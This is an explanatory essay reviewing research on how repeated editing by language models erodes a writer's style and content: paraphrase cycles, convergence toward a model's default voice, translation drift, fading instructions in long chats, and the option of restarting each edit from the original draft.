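A model that has to change the text in every round can't settle on one version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found they tended to alternate between two versions. In one example, a person had written that the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o mini had turned this into "dominating the minority". It changed "dominating" to "overpowering" in the eighth round and back in the ninth. The model kept swapping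 one dull verb for another and never returned to "steamrolling".

Wang and colleagues measure alternation between versions as 1 minus the average edit distance between a version and the one two rounds earlier. Paragraphs that a model repeatedly paraphrased scored 0.80, so each version differed by about 20% on average from the one two rounds earlier, while a single direct paraphrase changed about 68% of the text. Repeated polishing scored 0.86, but this score alone doesn't prove alternation, since a text that stopped changing would score 1.

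The cycle continued even when the researchers switched between four models or between differently worded prompts. Replacing 5% of each version with synonyms barely weakened it (the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73), though swapping words around weakened it more (to 0.62). A writer who changes a few words between rounds may therefore find that the text soon returns to much the same phrasing.

Wang and colleagues suggest that different models drift towards a shared optimum. Their evidence is that the other models' paraphrases became more and more predictable to one model. But they measured how predictable each version was from the previous one, which would increase whenever consecutive versions became more alike, whatever their style.

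### Whose style is left?

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing whether repeated rewriting replaces a text's original style. They trained a program to distinguish between texts by six language models and by human writers, treated as a single group, using features such as word categories and punctuation. Then they had several paraphrasing tools rewrite the texts three times in a row.

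The scores below combine precision and recall equally. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.14.

| Paraphrasing tool | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus (one sentence at a time) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With ChatGPT, 89% of the total drop came in the first round. Another program, which read the full text, mostly classified ChatGPT's paraphrases as ChatGPT's own writing, so the texts had moved towards the style of the model that rewrote them. On news articles, when the researchers counted ChatGPT as the right answer, the score was 0.65 after one and two rounds and 0.66 after three, so evidently most of the change towards ChatGPT's style happened in the first round.

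This is better evidence that text moves towards a model's style than the studies of edit distance, but it doesn't measure individual voices, because the program treated all the human writers as one author. The tools are also old, and paraphrasing involves much more rewording than a request for corrections does.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, show that a text doesn't always stabilize when it is repeatedly rewritten. They had small models translate texts into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. After ten rounds through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000 for dropping a rock, and after 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it. When the models rephrased English articles instead,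 the wording diverged quickly, and factual accuracy was still declining after 100 rounds.

Randomness seems to have caused much of this drift. At a temperature close to 0, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised, whereas at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. Stricter prompts also preserved more of the content. The experiment didn't measure voice, and its results probably overstate the losses from repeated editing, because translation replaces every word.

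Repeated rewriting can therefore replace a text's style, but the steady 20% per round in the earlier calculation seems too gradual for most of these cases. When the request stays the same, the first round usually makes most of the changes. The effect is less clear when the writer asks for something different each time, as people usually do. Asking for a "shorter" text and then a "warmer" one could cause many new changes each time. Van Nuenen's results on contractions and function words can't show whether this happens, because each test started from the same original stories rather than from an earlier rewrite.

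### When early instructions fade

Suppose the writer of the boat paragraph begins a chat with "Keep my dialect" and then asks for five revisions. Her draft is now only one of six versions in the context. If she then types "Make it shorter", she could mean her draft, but the model will probably take "it" to mean its latest version. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses "Make it shorter" as an example of a follow-up, and its method for labelling conversations records whether a message refers to the user's earlier words or the model's.

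Her instruction about dialect may also lose influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots standing instructions and had them talk to each other. The bots, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the instructions as the conversation grows.

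Those models are very old now, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research from the same year in which several types of model followed instructions less reliably as conversations got longer. It also cites a 2024 study in which models gradually stopped following the limits users had set and went back to their default way of answering. If the same thing happens in editing, a model could start correcting "Me and my brother" again halfway through a long chat. These studies covered assigned roles and general instructions, though, and didn't track an author's voice.

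Models can also do worse when a writer explains what she wants a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six generation tasks, with a simulated user giving the instructions either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations according to the abstract, or 35% lower according to a figure caption. The models became somewhat less capable and much less consistent, and when a model made a mistake, it tended not to recover.

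Liu, Zhu and colleagues dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They argue that models can still do the task but misread what the user intends, and they report that a method for correcting this greatly reduces the drop. Under either explanation, a writer would do well to repeat her limits when they matter. "Make it shorter, but keep my dialect and don't reword the sentences you leave in" leaves the model less to infer than "Make it shorter" does.

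### Writing back and forth

A writer may also rework each version before sending it back to the model, which could restore some of her voice. Suppose the model closes 20% of the remaining distance to its default style in each round, and she then reverses 10% of the total shift away from her own style. The text will settle about 64% of the way to the default instead of all the way. If she reverses half of the shift each time, it will settle at about 17%. These figures are invented too, but they show that how much she edits between rounds could matter at least as much as the number of rounds.

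None of the studies here follows people through many rounds of editing with a model. The closest evidence comes from Baumler and colleagues' experiment, in which people did a single round of editing on a model's drafts to make them sound like themselves. Different people's edited texts were much more similar in style than texts they had written alone (g = 1.42), but less similar than the model's unedited drafts (g = −0.69). We don't know whether more rounds would bring the edited texts closer to the variety of people's own writing or move them further from it.

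The writer's own habits could change as well. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to a model's suggestions may strengthen the model's influence on people's writing. If a writer picks up the model's phrasing, her later drafts will match its edits more closely, so comparing an edited text with her recent work would underestimate how much her style has changed.

### Does going back to the original help?

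A writer could avoid chained edits by returning to her own draft each time and listing everything she wants in one message. Her wording would then go through the model only once. If each pass moved the text 20% of the remaining distance toward the model's default style, her fifth version would be 20% of the way there, compared with 67% if the edits were chained.

None of these experiments directly compared the two ways of working. The indirect evidence for starting again from a clean copy is stronger for content than for voice. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of a document after one round trip and 71.5% after ten, so starting again should prevent much of the accumulated damage. Laban and Hayashi's results also support giving all the instructions at once. But in Tripto and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT removed most of the recognisable style in the first round, so returning to the original before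 every paraphrase would have saved little of it. A request that limits rewording in that first round would probably preserve more of the writer's voice.

Starting again has drawbacks. She would lose any changes she liked unless she had copied them into her draft, and some requests make sense only after an earlier one. A model that gets five requests at once may edit more heavily than one that gets a single request. She could instead continue from the latest version and attach the original for comparison, though this makes the context longer. Wang and colleagues tried something similar by showing the model the previous version along with the current one. But they told it to produce something different from both, so it cycled through three versions instead of two.

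To test these options, researchers could give a model the same personal essays and the same five requests under three conditions. In the first, each edit would build on the last. In the second, the model would also see the author's original every time. In the third, it would apply all the requests so far to the original. Researchers could then compare the five versions from each condition with the author's other writing to see how much of the voice each condition preserves, and check the facts separately to see whether the edits kept the content.
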